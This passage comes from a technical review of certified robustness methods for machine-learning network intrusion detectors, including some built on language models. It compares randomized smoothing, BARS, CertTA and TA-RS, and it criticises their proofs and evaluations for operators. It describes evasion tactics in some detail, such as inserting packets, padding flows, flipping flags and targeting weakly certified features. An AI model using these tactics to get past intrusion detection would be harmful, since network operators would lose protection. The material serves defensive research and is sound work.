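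### When a packet count moves the rate

The scheme's weakness is that features depend on one another. Suppose the intruder adds 50 packets to the workstation's 40-second session, raising the count from 120 to 170. The normalised count rises by 0.05, which is within a budget of ε = 0.05. But the packet rate also rises, from 3 to 4.25 per second. If rates in the training data ran from 0 to 10 per second, the normalised rate rises by 0.125, two and a half times the budget, although the scheme assumes that the rate is fixed.

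Li acknowledges that the attack model doesn't enforce such dependencies, require whole-number packet counts, or check that the attack still works. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. UNSW-NB15's source load, for example, is the number of bits per second from the source, so it changes when the attacker sends more bytes in the same time. A certificate restricted to directly controllable features, like the one in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, doesn't cover the flow the intruder would actually produce.

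A later paper by the same author, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026), measures how much this matters. It uses conformal prediction, in which the detector returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, here 95 per cent. This guarantee holds on average across flows rather than for each one, but the experiment on features is relevant to both kinds of guarantee. After every change to the controllable features, software recomputes the rates, means and totals that depend on them. Li notes that these recomputed values can change by more than ε.

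Li trained language-model detectors on RT-IoT2022 with three sets of inputs. The attacker could query the detector's scores and tried 20 random changes of up to 0.15 per feature on each flow, keeping the most damaging one.

| What the detector reads | Accuracy on unaltered flows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 fields | 99.4 to 99.6% | 5 to 12% |
| Controllable fields masked | 94.2% | 93.2% |
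| Dependent fields removed as well | 85.7 to 92.2% | 85.7 to 92.2% |

When only the controllable fields were masked, attacks could still change the model's input through the dependent fields, which reduced coverage (the share of flows whose label set contains the true label) by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Removing the dependent fields prevented this, and the model received text identical to the original in all 180 attack attempts. However, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered flows by 7 to 14 percentage points.

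The leaky version was more accurate under attack than the restricted one, but Li tested it on only one model, and 20 random tries fall far short of a worst-case attack. An intruder can also influence the restricted version's five remaining fields, which are the flow's duration and four statistics on the replies. He can lengthen a session by keeping it open and affect the replies by choosing his requests. Li finds dependent features by changing the controllable ones at random and recording what else changes, so the procedure detects only the dependencies that someone has programmed into the recomputation. The guarantee is exact for the modelled attacker, but an attacker on the real network may be stronger.

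Engineers could repair smoothing without dropping the dependent features by making the recomputation part of the base classifier. They would add noise to the quantities the intruder sets, such as packets, bytes and duration, recompute the rates and averages from the noisy values, and pass the result to the detector. The certificate would then cover the dependent features however far they moved. This works for features that can be calculated exactly from totals. The standard deviation of the gaps between packets depends on when each packet left, so covering it would require adding noise to the packet times.

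### Certified detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector that labels everything benign can have high overall certified accuracy if most of the test set is benign. Balancing the classes prevents this, but an average over classes can still hide failures on malicious flows. In Li's experiments on controllable features, adversarial attacks on HIKARI-2021 changed the labels of 31 per cent of all correctly classified flows and 57 per cent of correctly classified malicious flows, averaged over the language models. On CIC-IDS-2018 the figures were 69 and 78 per cent.

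Even the figures for malicious flows don't measure evasion exactly, because they include attacks that the detector relabelled as a different kind of attack, which would still raise an alarm. The same distinction affects certificates. Suppose that 45 per cent of a flow's noisy copies are labelled "denial of service", 45 per cent "scanning" and 10 per cent "benign". A certificate for the exact class has a radius of zero. If the operator only needs a guarantee that the detector will raise an alarm, the two attack labels can be combined into a malicious share of 90 per cent, which gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25.

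The relevant measure for evasion is therefore the certified detection rate, which is the share of malicious flows that raise an alarm and would still raise one after any change in the agreed set. It needs to be calculated separately for each class of attack. In Li's example from conformal prediction, overall coverage was close to the 95 per cent target, but coverage of the worst class was 48 per cent on HIKARI-2021 and 60 per cent on CIC-IDS-2018. More calibration data did not help. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised worst-class coverage to 98 and 94 per cent respectively, but produced larger label sets on HIKARI-2021.

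Tests also establish less about attack classes with few examples. If a detector certified all 36 infiltration flows in the corrected 2017 dataset, the operator could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true certification rate was above 92 per cent.

A certified detection rate means nothing without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that always raises an alarm has a certified detection rate of 100 per cent. The two are linked through the alarm threshold. Suppose the smoothed detector raises an alarm whenever the malicious share of the noisy copies is at least t, instead of always using one half. By the argument behind the smoothing theorem, a shift of length d can lower a malicious share p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Setting this equal to t gives a certified radius of

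R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t))

for a malicious flow. For a benign flow with malicious share q below t, the radius within which it cannot trigger an alarm is σ(Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The table gives both at σ = 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

| Alarm threshold t | Malicious flow, p = 0.90 | Benign flow, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Lowering a detector's threshold makes evasion harder and false alarms easier to provoke. An operator can compare two detectors' certified detection fairly only after setting their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on the same benign traffic.

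Certificates on benign flows are the ones relevant to alarm flooding. They prove that small changes to routine traffic, such as those an intruder might make from a compromised machine, won't trigger an alarm. They don't protect against an intruder who floods staff with alarms by launching real scans from a machine he is willing to lose. A robust detector should raise those alarms because they are correct.

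### False alarms and abstentions on a million flows a day

If a plant's network carries one million flows a day, ten of them malicious, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all ten malicious flows, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Checking every alarm would take about 84 hours of work a day at five minutes each. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 per cent to get one false alarm for each real one.

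Abstentions can be much worse. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing*, one of the two detectors for CIC-IDS-2018 abstained on 8 per cent of the test flows. The same rate on this network would mean 80,000 abstentions a day. If the staff had to review them all, they would have 81 times as much to check. If the operator ignored them, the detector would miss about one attack a day on average, assuming malicious flows caused abstentions as often as benign ones.

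The 8 per cent figure comes from a test set of 160 flows, 40 from each of four classes, only one of which was benign. Because this is not natural traffic, the calculation shows the scale of the problem and is not a forecast. The 12 or so abstentions could all have been on malicious flows, or all on benign ones, which would be 30 per cent of the benign flows. Even if there were no abstentions on the 40 benign flows, the true rate on benign traffic could be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, which would limit abstentions to about 1,000 a day, would require roughly 3,000 benign flows without a single abstention.

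Conformal prediction has a similar difficulty. Li sends a flow to an analyst unless the detector returns exactly one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, with random changes of up to 0.15, the method reached its coverage target by returning an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, so at least 80 per cent of those flows must have gone to an analyst. Li also warns that a high referral rate may only reflect a cautious threshold, so an operator should measure the rate on unaltered traffic before treating a rise as a sign of attack.

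### Delay and drift

A detector that reads flow records can't give a final verdict until the flow ends or the exporter closes the record. The workstation's session lasts 40 seconds, by which time the commands have reached the pumps. Closing records every few seconds would allow earlier alarms but change the features, so the detector would need retraining and new certificates.

Smoothing adds computing time. The experiments in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* took one to two hours for each model and dataset on a single high-end graphics processor. On CIC-IDS-2018, that time covered 160 flows at three noise levels, or about 7 to 15 seconds per certificate (less if the time includes the comparison runs). A network with a million flows a day produces almost 12 a second, so certifying all of them would take roughly 90 to 170 processors. The live system has to classify several noisy copies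 of every flow, even though an operator doesn't need a radius for each one. Small neural networks and decision trees would need far less computation than the eight-billion-parameter language models used in the experiments.

Drift, a gradual change in normal traffic, affects the two kinds of guarantee differently. A conformal guarantee requires live traffic to resemble the calibration data, and Li recommends recalibrating when measurements show drift instead of at fixed intervals. A smoothing certificate for a particular flow remains true as long as the detector stays the same, but the certified detection rate goes out of date because the test flows no longer represent the network's attacks and routine traffic. Li's experiments separated training and test flows by text description, not by date, so they don't show how quickly the rate goes out of date.

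Retraining replaces the base classifier, which invalidates every certificate. Recertifying 10,000 test flows at 7 to 15 seconds each would take one processor about 20 to 42 hours, too long for a detector that engineers retrain every night. Retraining may also rescale the features, so that the same normalised budget corresponds to a different number of seconds or bytes.

### Whether real intruders attack the model

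Some researchers think this is the wrong problem to work on. The best-known statement of that view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, an industry-academic collaboration by Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. It also argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that are continually retrained.

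*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real intruders have no access to the model's gradients, that outsiders normally can't query the detector, and that the features constrain one another. The practical attacks are therefore simple changes made blindly, and most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Some would not have served a real attacker's goals, and others were the work of academics with no malicious intent. The paper recommends cheaper measures around the model.

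The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, since a successful evasion raises no alarm for anyone to investigate. More directly, a certificate covers any change that stays inside the certified set, whether the attacker finds it blindly, by random search or with gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random modifications and keep the best one. Alatwi and Morisset point out that an intruder inside a network may get enough feedback for this by observing whether his connection still receives an answer. He may not need feedback at all, because Li's attacks on controllable features used only a substitute model trained on public data.

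Blind changes can sharply reduce detection. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues on CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic, in which the attacker added random amounts to three features: bytes exchanged, duration and packet count. The detectors caught 93 to 97 per cent of malicious flows before the attack and 31 to 34 per cent during it.

This result supports concern about evasion, but not certification as currently practised. The random amounts ranged over each feature's whole interval, so many of the changes would fall far outside a budget of 0.05. A simpler defence, removing the three features, raised detection to between 76 and 89 per cent, whereas retraining on altered flows raised it to between 49 and 60 per cent. Han and colleagues likewise cut the success of their attack by more than half in most cases by removing the features that it manipulated most.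 If the detector doesn't use a feature, changing that feature can't affect the verdict, so no proof of robustness to that change is needed.

Most operators will probably benefit more at first from reducing false alarms and dropping features that an intruder can set freely than from certification. Certification is easier to justify when the detector needs those features to catch an important attack, or when a buyer has to compare products and can't rely on the attack tests each vendor chose.

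### Items in a usable requirement

A requirement that a supplier could meet, and that a tester could check, would state the following. The examples are for the pumping station.

1. The exact detector, including the flow exporter, feature scaling, model, alarm threshold and number of noisy copies.
2. The intruder's position. For example, he controls the engineering workstation but not the controller.
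3. What the attack must still achieve, such as stopping the pumps within two minutes. This limits how much delay the intruder can accept.
4. The permitted changes to the traffic in physical units, such as up to 50 extra packets, 5,000 extra bytes and 60 seconds of delay, with rules for recomputing every feature that depends on them.
5. The protected verdict, which for most operators is "alarm" and not a particular class of attack.
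6. The minimum certified detection rate for each class of attack, with the number of test flows and a confidence bound.
7. The maximum number of false alarms per day on the plant's own traffic, at the same alarm threshold.
8. The minimum share of benign flows with a certificate against false alarms, and the changes it covers.
9. The maximum number of abstentions per day on benign traffic, and whether an abstention raises an alarm.
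10. The longest acceptable time from the first malicious packet to the alarm, at peak load.
11. The events after which the supplier must repeat the tests, such as retraining, an exporter update, new equipment on the network or a measured change in normal traffic.

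## Certificates from random noise, measured on traffic detectors

Plain randomized smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature. That suits images, where every pixel measures brightness, but a flow record mixes bytes, seconds, counts and flags. Noise that barely affects the duration may make the packet count unrecognisable. Researchers who certify traffic detectors have therefore kept the smoothing theorem but fitted the noise to each feature, applied it to packets instead of features, or restricted it to the features an attacker can set.

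### Fitting the noise to each feature

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature i its own noise width wᵢ. Its program searches for good widths while the detector stays fixed, starting with the relative widths. If a noisy copy of a training flow gets the wrong verdict, the program narrows the noise to bring the copy back. If the verdict is right, it pushes the copy outwards towards the boundary. An extra term stops the widths from shrinking to zero. The program then scales all the widths together, starting from zero, to find the scale that gives the largest average certified radius on the training data.

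The simpler version of the method, BARS-L, rests on a change of units. Dividing each feature by its noise width turns the uneven noise into standard Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem applies in the new units. In the original units, the certificate covers every change δ for which

√(Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions where the detector tolerates more noise. The largest change it allows in feature i, if no other feature changes, is rᵢ = wᵢΦ⁻¹(p). Wang and colleagues report the mean of these values over all features and test inputs, counting a wrong verdict as zero. A second version, BARS-G, also replaces the Gaussian with other distributions.

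They tested three detectors. Kitsune, the autoencoder system described earlier, ran on packets from a network of Internet-connected devices. CADE, which flags flows that belong to no known class, and ACID, which sorts flows into known classes, ran on CIC-IDS-2018. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. The times below are for running BARS-G on one graphics processor, with 1,000 packets for Kitsune and up to 10,000 flows for CADE and ACID.

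| Detector and traffic | Plain smoothing | BARS-L | BARS-G | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai botnet data | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 20 s |
| Kitsune, SSDP flood data | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 | 20 s |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 11 s |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 3 s |
| CADE, DoS-Hulk | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 10 s |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.231 | 3 s |
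| ACID, benign | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 35 s |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 | 13 s |
| ACID, DDoS-HOIC | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 38 s |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 | 23 s |

BARS-L raises the mean radius by 15 per cent in the weakest case and almost fourfold in the strongest. It takes about as long as plain smoothing, whereas solver-based methods needed up to several hours for the same 1,000 Kitsune packets. At ACID's speed, one processor could certify a million flows in about an hour. Kitsune is harder to keep up with because it produces a result for every packet. Certifying the 709,137 test packets in the Mirai data would take about four hours at 20 milliseconds each.

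### What a mean radius hides

The mean radius is a poor basis for comparing BARS with plain smoothing. Suppose a detector reads two features and 90 per cent of noisy copies get the same verdict, so that Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.28. Plain smoothing with a noise width of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32 in each feature. BARS-L with noise widths of 0.1 and 0.4 gives radii of 0.13 and 0.51, so the mean is also 0.32. But if the intruder changes both features by the same amount, plain smoothing covers changes up to 0.23 and BARS-L only up to 0.12.

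A region with mean radius R over n features can cover a simultaneous change of at most R/√n in each feature, and it reaches that limit only if all the radii are equal. The version of Kitsune in these tests has 100 features, not 115, since it uses 100 autoencoders, one for each feature. On the Mirai data, plain smoothing therefore covers an average change of 0.020 in every feature at once. BARS-L covers at most 0.034, and could cover less than plain smoothing if some of its radii are very small.

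Some of the radii are small. When Wang and colleagues used them to explain how ACID recognises the DDoS-HOIC attack, the mean radius was 0.186, but the radius for the number of bytes in the initial TCP window was only 0.052. The sending machine chooses that number, so an intruder who knows this would change the window size rather than the better-protected features.

Uneven noise could still be very useful to an operator who knows which changes are feasible. If the limits are 50 packets and 60 seconds, the program could fit the ellipsoid to them. BARS instead fits it to the detector's own decision boundary, so it gives the most protection where the detector is already least sensitive.

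### Whether the BARS-G proof survives

BARS-G has the largest radii in the table, including the 0.42 on Kitsune. Its noise on a feature is Ψ(z), where z is standard Gaussian noise and Ψ is an increasing function. For every detector and class, Ψ involves a distribution that Wang and colleagues call ISRU, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does. The reported radius for a feature is Ψ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

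The function Ψ contains the Gaussian distribution function Φ, which was replaced with a simpler S-shaped curve to save time. On the Mirai data, this cut the time from 186 to 20 seconds and raised the mean radius from 0.16 to 0.42. The radius rose for all ten kinds of traffic. A larger proven radius looks suspicious when it comes from an approximation, since the increase could simply be error.

The approximation is probably harmless here. The proof holds for any increasing, symmetric Ψ, provided the program uses the same Ψ to draw the noise and to compute the radius. The approximation does change the noise, producing fewer extreme values. A draw 3.2 standard deviations from the centre becomes 19 units of noise with the exact function and about 7 with the approximate one. The detector then receives fewer heavily altered copies, which may explain the larger radii.

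The more serious problem is in the theorem for BARS-G. It compares the verdict at x under noise Ψ(z) with the verdict at x + δ under noise

Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(δ) + z) − δ.

For BARS-L, Ψ only multiplies by a width, so this expression reduces to Ψ(z). The original and altered inputs then receive the same noise, as the smoothing theorem requires. When Ψ is curved, the noise at the altered input depends on δ. Because δ is unknown during operation, the detector adds Ψ(z) instead, and the theorem does not cover the resulting verdict.

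An example with one feature shows that the difference matters. The base classifier labels an input benign if the feature lies between 0.34 and 0.46 and malicious otherwise, and the noise is exact ISRU noise with a scale of 0.1. At a feature value of 0, the classifier labels 99.1 per cent of noisy copies malicious, and the BARS-G formula gives a radius of 0.52. At a value of 0.40, 51 per cent of the copies fall in the benign interval, so the smoothed detector's verdict is benign, even though the change of 0.40 is well inside that radius. With the approximate function, a similar counterexample exists when more than about 99.7 per cent of copies get the same label.

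The BARS-G figures are therefore better treated as robustness scores than as certificates. The BARS-L proof holds for Kitsune. For CADE and ACID it needs a further condition, because Wang and colleagues fit separate noise widths to each traffic class, and the class is unknown on a live network. If the base classifier's first guess selects the widths, an altered flow may get different widths from the original, and the theorem no longer guarantees that both receive the same verdict. An operator would have to use one set of widths for all traffic, or also prove that the alteration does not change the guess.

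### Certificates against false alarms

BARS certifies only Kitsune's benign verdicts, on the grounds that inputs judged anomalous lie far from the decision boundary. The 0.34 for BARS-L therefore measures how far someone could shift ordinary traffic without setting off a false alarm, not how well Kitsune resists evasion. The same rule applies to CADE, where a certificate on a password-guessing flow proves only that small changes won't make it look like a new kind of traffic. No certificate covers a new attack disguised as a known class.

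The assumption that anomalous inputs are safely far away is doubtful, given how often Han and colleagues' attack evaded Kitsune. The smoothing theorem allows anomalous verdicts to be certified, so leaving them uncertified was an experimental choice that others could reverse. Of the three detectors, only ACID has certificates on attack flows that bear directly on evasion.

A large benign radius can also result from an insensitive detector. Raising Kitsune's alarm threshold moves the boundary further from normal traffic, which enlarges the radii and lets more attacks through. Wang and colleagues partly control for this by comparing versions of Kitsune with F1 scores of about 0.98. The mean radius was 4.55 with two autoencoders and 0.46 with 32. So an engineer could gain far more robustness against false alarms by changing the detector's design than by changing the noise, although the comparison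 uses BARS-G radii.

A Kitsune certificate also covers only one packet's feature vector. Kitsune computes its features from up to a minute of recent traffic, so delaying one packet changes the features of many later packets. The verdict on each of those packets would need its own certificate.

Retraining on noisy copies had more immediate benefits. In one CADE test, retraining with BARS-G noise cut the false-alarm rate on benign flows from 5.0 to 2.8 per cent, and the detector missed no flows of the new class. Ordinary Gaussian noise cut the rate to 3.0 per cent. A rate of 2.8 per cent would still produce 28,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day.

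Retraining also made ACID harder to evade, in an attack test that allowed changes of up to 0.2 per feature to FTP password-guessing flows.

| Training | Random changes | PGD | Blind Adversarial Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% evade | 100% | 100% |
| Plain noise | 11% | 48% | 100% |
| BARS-L noise | 28% | 45% | 85% |
| BARS-G noise | 20% | 40% | 85% |

Blind Adversarial Perturbations trains a generative network to produce the changes. The attack still succeeded 85 per cent of the time against the best-trained detector, using changes larger than most of the certified radii. It edited feature vectors because it could not reconstruct packets from CICFlowMeter's output.

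Wang and colleagues also propose treating a small radius as a sign of evasion. They altered botnet flows until ACID classified them as benign, then flagged every flow with a BARS-G radius below 0.15. This caught all the altered flows, with a precision of 0.95. If the test included the whole certification set of 13,249 benign and 5,646 botnet flows, about 325 benign flows, or 2.5 per cent, were also flagged. The attacker in this test did not know about the check. An attacker who did could keep changing a flow until its radius was large, as Ghiasi and colleagues did with images.

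### Smoothing packets instead of features

An intruder who inserts a dummy packet moves every later entry in a list of packet sizes along by one place, so the change to the list isn't small. Wang and colleagues note that BARS can't be used for detectors that read sequences, which need a different formal analysis. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies against padding, delay and inserted packets together. It applies all three when generating the noisy copies and derives a certified region that allows for the combination.

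A simplified construction shows how one vote can cover both kinds of change. To make a noisy copy, delete each packet with probability q and add Gaussian noise of width σ to the sizes of the rest. Suppose a share p of the copies is malicious. If the intruder inserts k dummy packets, all of them disappear from a share qᵏ of the new copies, and those copies look like noisy copies of the flow without the insertions. If he also pads the original packets by an L2 distance d, the malicious share is still at least

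qᵏΦ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The verdict holds as long as this exceeds one half. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers six dummy packets without padding, or three with padding up to 1.84σ, but not six packets and the full padding limit together. CertTA derives its regions differently, but any joint certificate has to account for combinations of dummy packets and padding.

In the same example, protecting against insertion leaves the detector with few packets to work with. With 90 per cent deletion, it receives about 12 of the 120 packets in the engineering workstation's session and must still recognise the attack in 99 per cent of copies. Covering 20 dummy packets would require a deletion rate of about 97 per cent, leaving around four packets.

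Adding noise to packets also covers dependent features such as rates and averages, because the flow exporter recomputes them for each noisy copy. The certificate bounds the intruder's changes in units an engineer can check, such as bytes of padding and milliseconds of delay.

Yan and colleagues tested six supervised models on the TIISSRC23 dataset and on CICDOH20, which contains encrypted DNS traffic. The models range from conventional machine learning on flow statistics (kFP) to large neural networks that take raw bytes as input (YaTC and TrafficFormer), and include versions of Kitsune and Whisper retrained with labels. The attacks were Blanket, which uses a generative network, Amoeba, which uses reinforcement learning, and Prism, which models traffic explicitly. The baselines were plain smoothing, BARS, and RS-Del, which randomly deletes parts of a sequence.

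In the reported comparison, CertTA gives much stronger guarantees than all three baselines and loses very little accuracy on unaltered traffic. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of attacks. Certificates from plain smoothing and BARS cover only additive changes, so they don't apply to an attack that also inserts packets. The comparison is relevant to an operator who expects mixed attacks, but it is less informative about which method would give tighter guarantees against padding alone.

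CertTA can also work alongside an anomaly detector. Small changes to an intruder's traffic stay within the certified region, and large ones risk looking abnormal. Yan and colleagues found that the combination's defence success rate stayed high as they varied attack strength. But only the certified model has a proof, so heavily altered traffic that resembles normal use could pass both. The anomaly detector also adds its own false alarms.

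Others can use the published materials to repeat a reduced version of the experiments, with one model and one dataset, in about eleven hours of computing. Yan and colleagues estimate that the full set could take several weeks. The shorter run time would make it practical for a buyer to run a small test on its own plant's traffic, provided it has labelled attacks to test on.

### Noise only on controllable features

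*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a July 2026 preprint by Li, introduces TA-RS, a method that adds Gaussian noise only to features that its controllability scheme classes as directly controllable. The standard theorem then holds for changes to those features, as long as the others keep their values. The two detectors are the language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

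The main difficulty was getting the models to tolerate noise. When Li trained them only on clean flows, the models certified 14 to 57 per cent of test flows at an L2 radius of 0.05, and three of the four results were no better than guessing. Adding two noisy copies of every training flow raised this to between 68 and 100 per cent. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.05 with σ = 0.25. For the last column, Li trained and certified the models with noise on all features, so those certificates also cover changes to features the attacker cannot directly control.

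| Dataset and model | Clean training | TA-RS, 2 noisy copies | TA-RS, 4 noisy copies | Noise on all features, 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 21% | 76% | 61% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33% | 82% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | not reported | 4% | 76% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | not reported | 10% | 69% | 60% |

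The standard training recipe worked poorly on RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from many different devices. The LLaMA3 detector abstained on 78 per cent of flows and Qwen3 on 60 per cent. Training with four noisy copies per flow cut abstention to 12 and 3 per cent respectively and brought certified accuracy close to the level on CIC-IDS-2018. But the same change lowered LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76 to 61 per cent. An operator would therefore have to choose the number of copies using validation data from its own network.

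The preprint's largest claimed gain is 72 percentage points. On CIC-IDS-2018 with LLaMA3, TA-RS certified 76 per cent of flows and abstained on 8 per cent, whereas smoothing over all features certified 4 per cent and abstained on 68 per cent. Both tests used the same model, which was trained with noise only on the controllable features, so the all-feature test added noise that was absent from its training. When Li trained a model for all-feature noise, the gap fell to 19 points. On HIKARI-2021, the model trained this way certified 99 per cent of flows, compared with 82 per cent for TA-RS with LLaMA3.

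Li also tested whether choosing the controllable features affects certified accuracy, by taking models trained with noise on all features and certifying them with noise on random feature sets of the same size as the controllable set. Averaged over all six cases, certified accuracy was 72 per cent for the random sets and 70 per cent for the controllable set. Training with the noise later used for certification therefore explains most of the improvement. The controllable set is still preferable because its certificate applies to changes an intruder can make.

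Language models may also be unnecessary. XGBoost, a standard method that builds many decision trees, runs without a graphics processor. It certified 74 per cent of RT-IoT2022 flows under TA-RS without any noise training, almost the same as LLaMA3 after the improved recipe. On CIC-IDS-2018, it certified 73 per cent with noise on all features, compared with 57 per cent for LLaMA3 trained for that noise.

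### The range of changes that TA-RS covers

The results above are for an L2 radius of 0.05. Covering a budget of ε = 0.05 in every controllable feature requires an L2 radius of 0.19 on CIC-IDS-2018, 0.25 on HIKARI-2021 and 0.26 on RT-IoT2022. At these radii, certified accuracy for LLaMA3 and Qwen3 respectively was 69 and 55 per cent on CIC-IDS-2018, and 65 and 100 per cent on HIKARI-2021. On RT-IoT2022, it was about 65 per cent for both models with the improved training.

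A budget of ε = 0.15 can't be certified at this noise level. It requires radii of 0.56, 0.75 and 0.78 on the three datasets, but with 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 0.46. That radius covers a budget of up to 0.12 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.09 on the other two datasets.

More noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.5, the median certified radius was 0.76 for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.91 for Qwen3 on HIKARI-2021. In those two cases, at least half of the flows that received a verdict therefore had a radius large enough for ε = 0.15. The median includes incorrect verdicts, so some of those flows may have been misclassified.

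Qwen3's results on HIKARI-2021 are suspiciously good, because it certified every test flow even at σ = 1.00, where noise would hide most of the information in the 25 controllable features. The model probably relies on the other 57. That may be sensible if those features reflect the attack and the intruder can't change them. But their usefulness may also be an accident of how the dataset was made, as with the time-to-live values in UNSW-NB15. Only a test on another network could distinguish the two explanations.

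Features that take only a few values cause a different problem. Five of the 14 controllable features on CIC-IDS-2018 are TCP flags, coded as 0 or 1. Setting one flag changes its value by 1.0, more than twice the largest radius available at σ = 0.25. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because no change inside the radius can flip one. The certificate is therefore true but of little use, since an attacker would flip flags. On RT-IoT2022, changing the protocol moves that feature by at least 0.5, which also exceeds the largest radius. In practice, the proof applies to changes in counts, sizes and times while flags and protocols stay the same.

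The size of a unit of change is also unclear. The preprint describes flags and counts as scaled by their range, but it names a standard scaler, which normally divides by the standard deviation. With packet counts from 0 to 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, ε = 0.05 would mean 50 packets under the first scaling and 5 under the second. A buyer could not convert these certificates into a permitted number of packets without knowing which scaling was used.

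The overall figures average over large differences between attacks. On RT-IoT2022 with four noisy copies, certified accuracy for individual classes ranged from 18 to 100 per cent. Each class had at most 40 test flows, so its figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Abstention rates also differed noticeably when certification was repeated. Qwen3 abstained on 14 per cent of CIC-IDS-2018 flows in the main experiment and on 23 per cent in a later one with the same settings. With 1,000 noisy copies, the 23 per cent fell to 17.5 per cent, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

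Li also attacked the smoothed detectors with altered flows that had fooled an XGBoost model. At ε = 0.05, these attacks succeeded against 8.6 per cent of the CIC-IDS-2018 flows that Qwen3 had classified correctly. The certificate at an L2 radius of 0.05 left 32.5 per cent of all test flows uncertified. Part of the gap between these figures comes from flows the detector misclassified even without an attack, and part from the weakness of attacks designed for another model. The result is consistent with the certificates, but it doesn't show how many uncertified flows are safe.

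Training on one network gave no protection on another. Li trained LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021 and tested it on three classes of CIC-IDS-2018 flows, then did the reverse. Both times, certified accuracy was 33.3 per cent with no abstentions, the same score a detector would get by giving every flow the same label. A low abstention rate therefore does not show that a detector has adapted to a new plant.

### Comparing the guarantees

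These certificates can't be ranked by radius, because they cover different changes.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Changes covered by the proof | Main gap for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | Every feature, equally | Any feature-vector change within an L2 ball | Large noise needed for many features |
| BARS-L | Every feature, by fitted widths | Changes within an ellipsoid | Certificates on Kitsune limit only false alarms |
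| BARS-G | Every feature, through a curved function | None for the detector as deployed | The theorem uses noise that depends on the unknown change |
| CertTA | Packets | Padding, delay and insertion within a joint region | Protection against many inserted packets hides most of the traffic |
| TA-RS | Directly controllable features | L2 changes to those features while all others stay fixed | Rates and averages move when packet counts do |

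If the intruder adds 50 packets to the workstation's session, the TA-RS certificate doesn't cover the change, because the packet rate rises too. BARS-L allows the rate to change as long as the whole altered flow record stays inside the ellipsoid. CertTA addresses packet insertion directly, but a certificate for 50 extra packets in a session of 120 would be hard to obtain if it depended on random deletion.

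For a new detector that reads flow records, the most promising design may combine these methods. Engineers could add noise to packets or basic totals, as described earlier, and match the noise widths to the changes an intruder can practically make. The model could be a set of decision trees or a small neural network, which can classify 10,000 noisy copies in milliseconds. The evaluation would also need data from an industrial control network, because the BARS, CertTA and TA-RS experiments used only traffic from office testbeds, encrypted DNS and Internet-connected devices.

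## Exact verification of small networks and decision trees

Exact verification analyzes a detector's arithmetic instead of sampling noisy copies of its input. The proof applies to the unmodified detector, so the operator needs no votes or abstentions, and sampling error cannot make a certificate false. The certified region can also be a box with a separate limit for each feature, such as 50 packets and 10 seconds, which fits a perturbation budget better than an L2 ball. However, computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the model.

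### Interval bounds on two neurons

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in a neural network, one layer at a time. Consider a toy detector that reads only the workstation's packet count p and duration d, in normalised units. It has two neurons, both of which apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(2p + d)

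h₂ = ReLU(2p − d)

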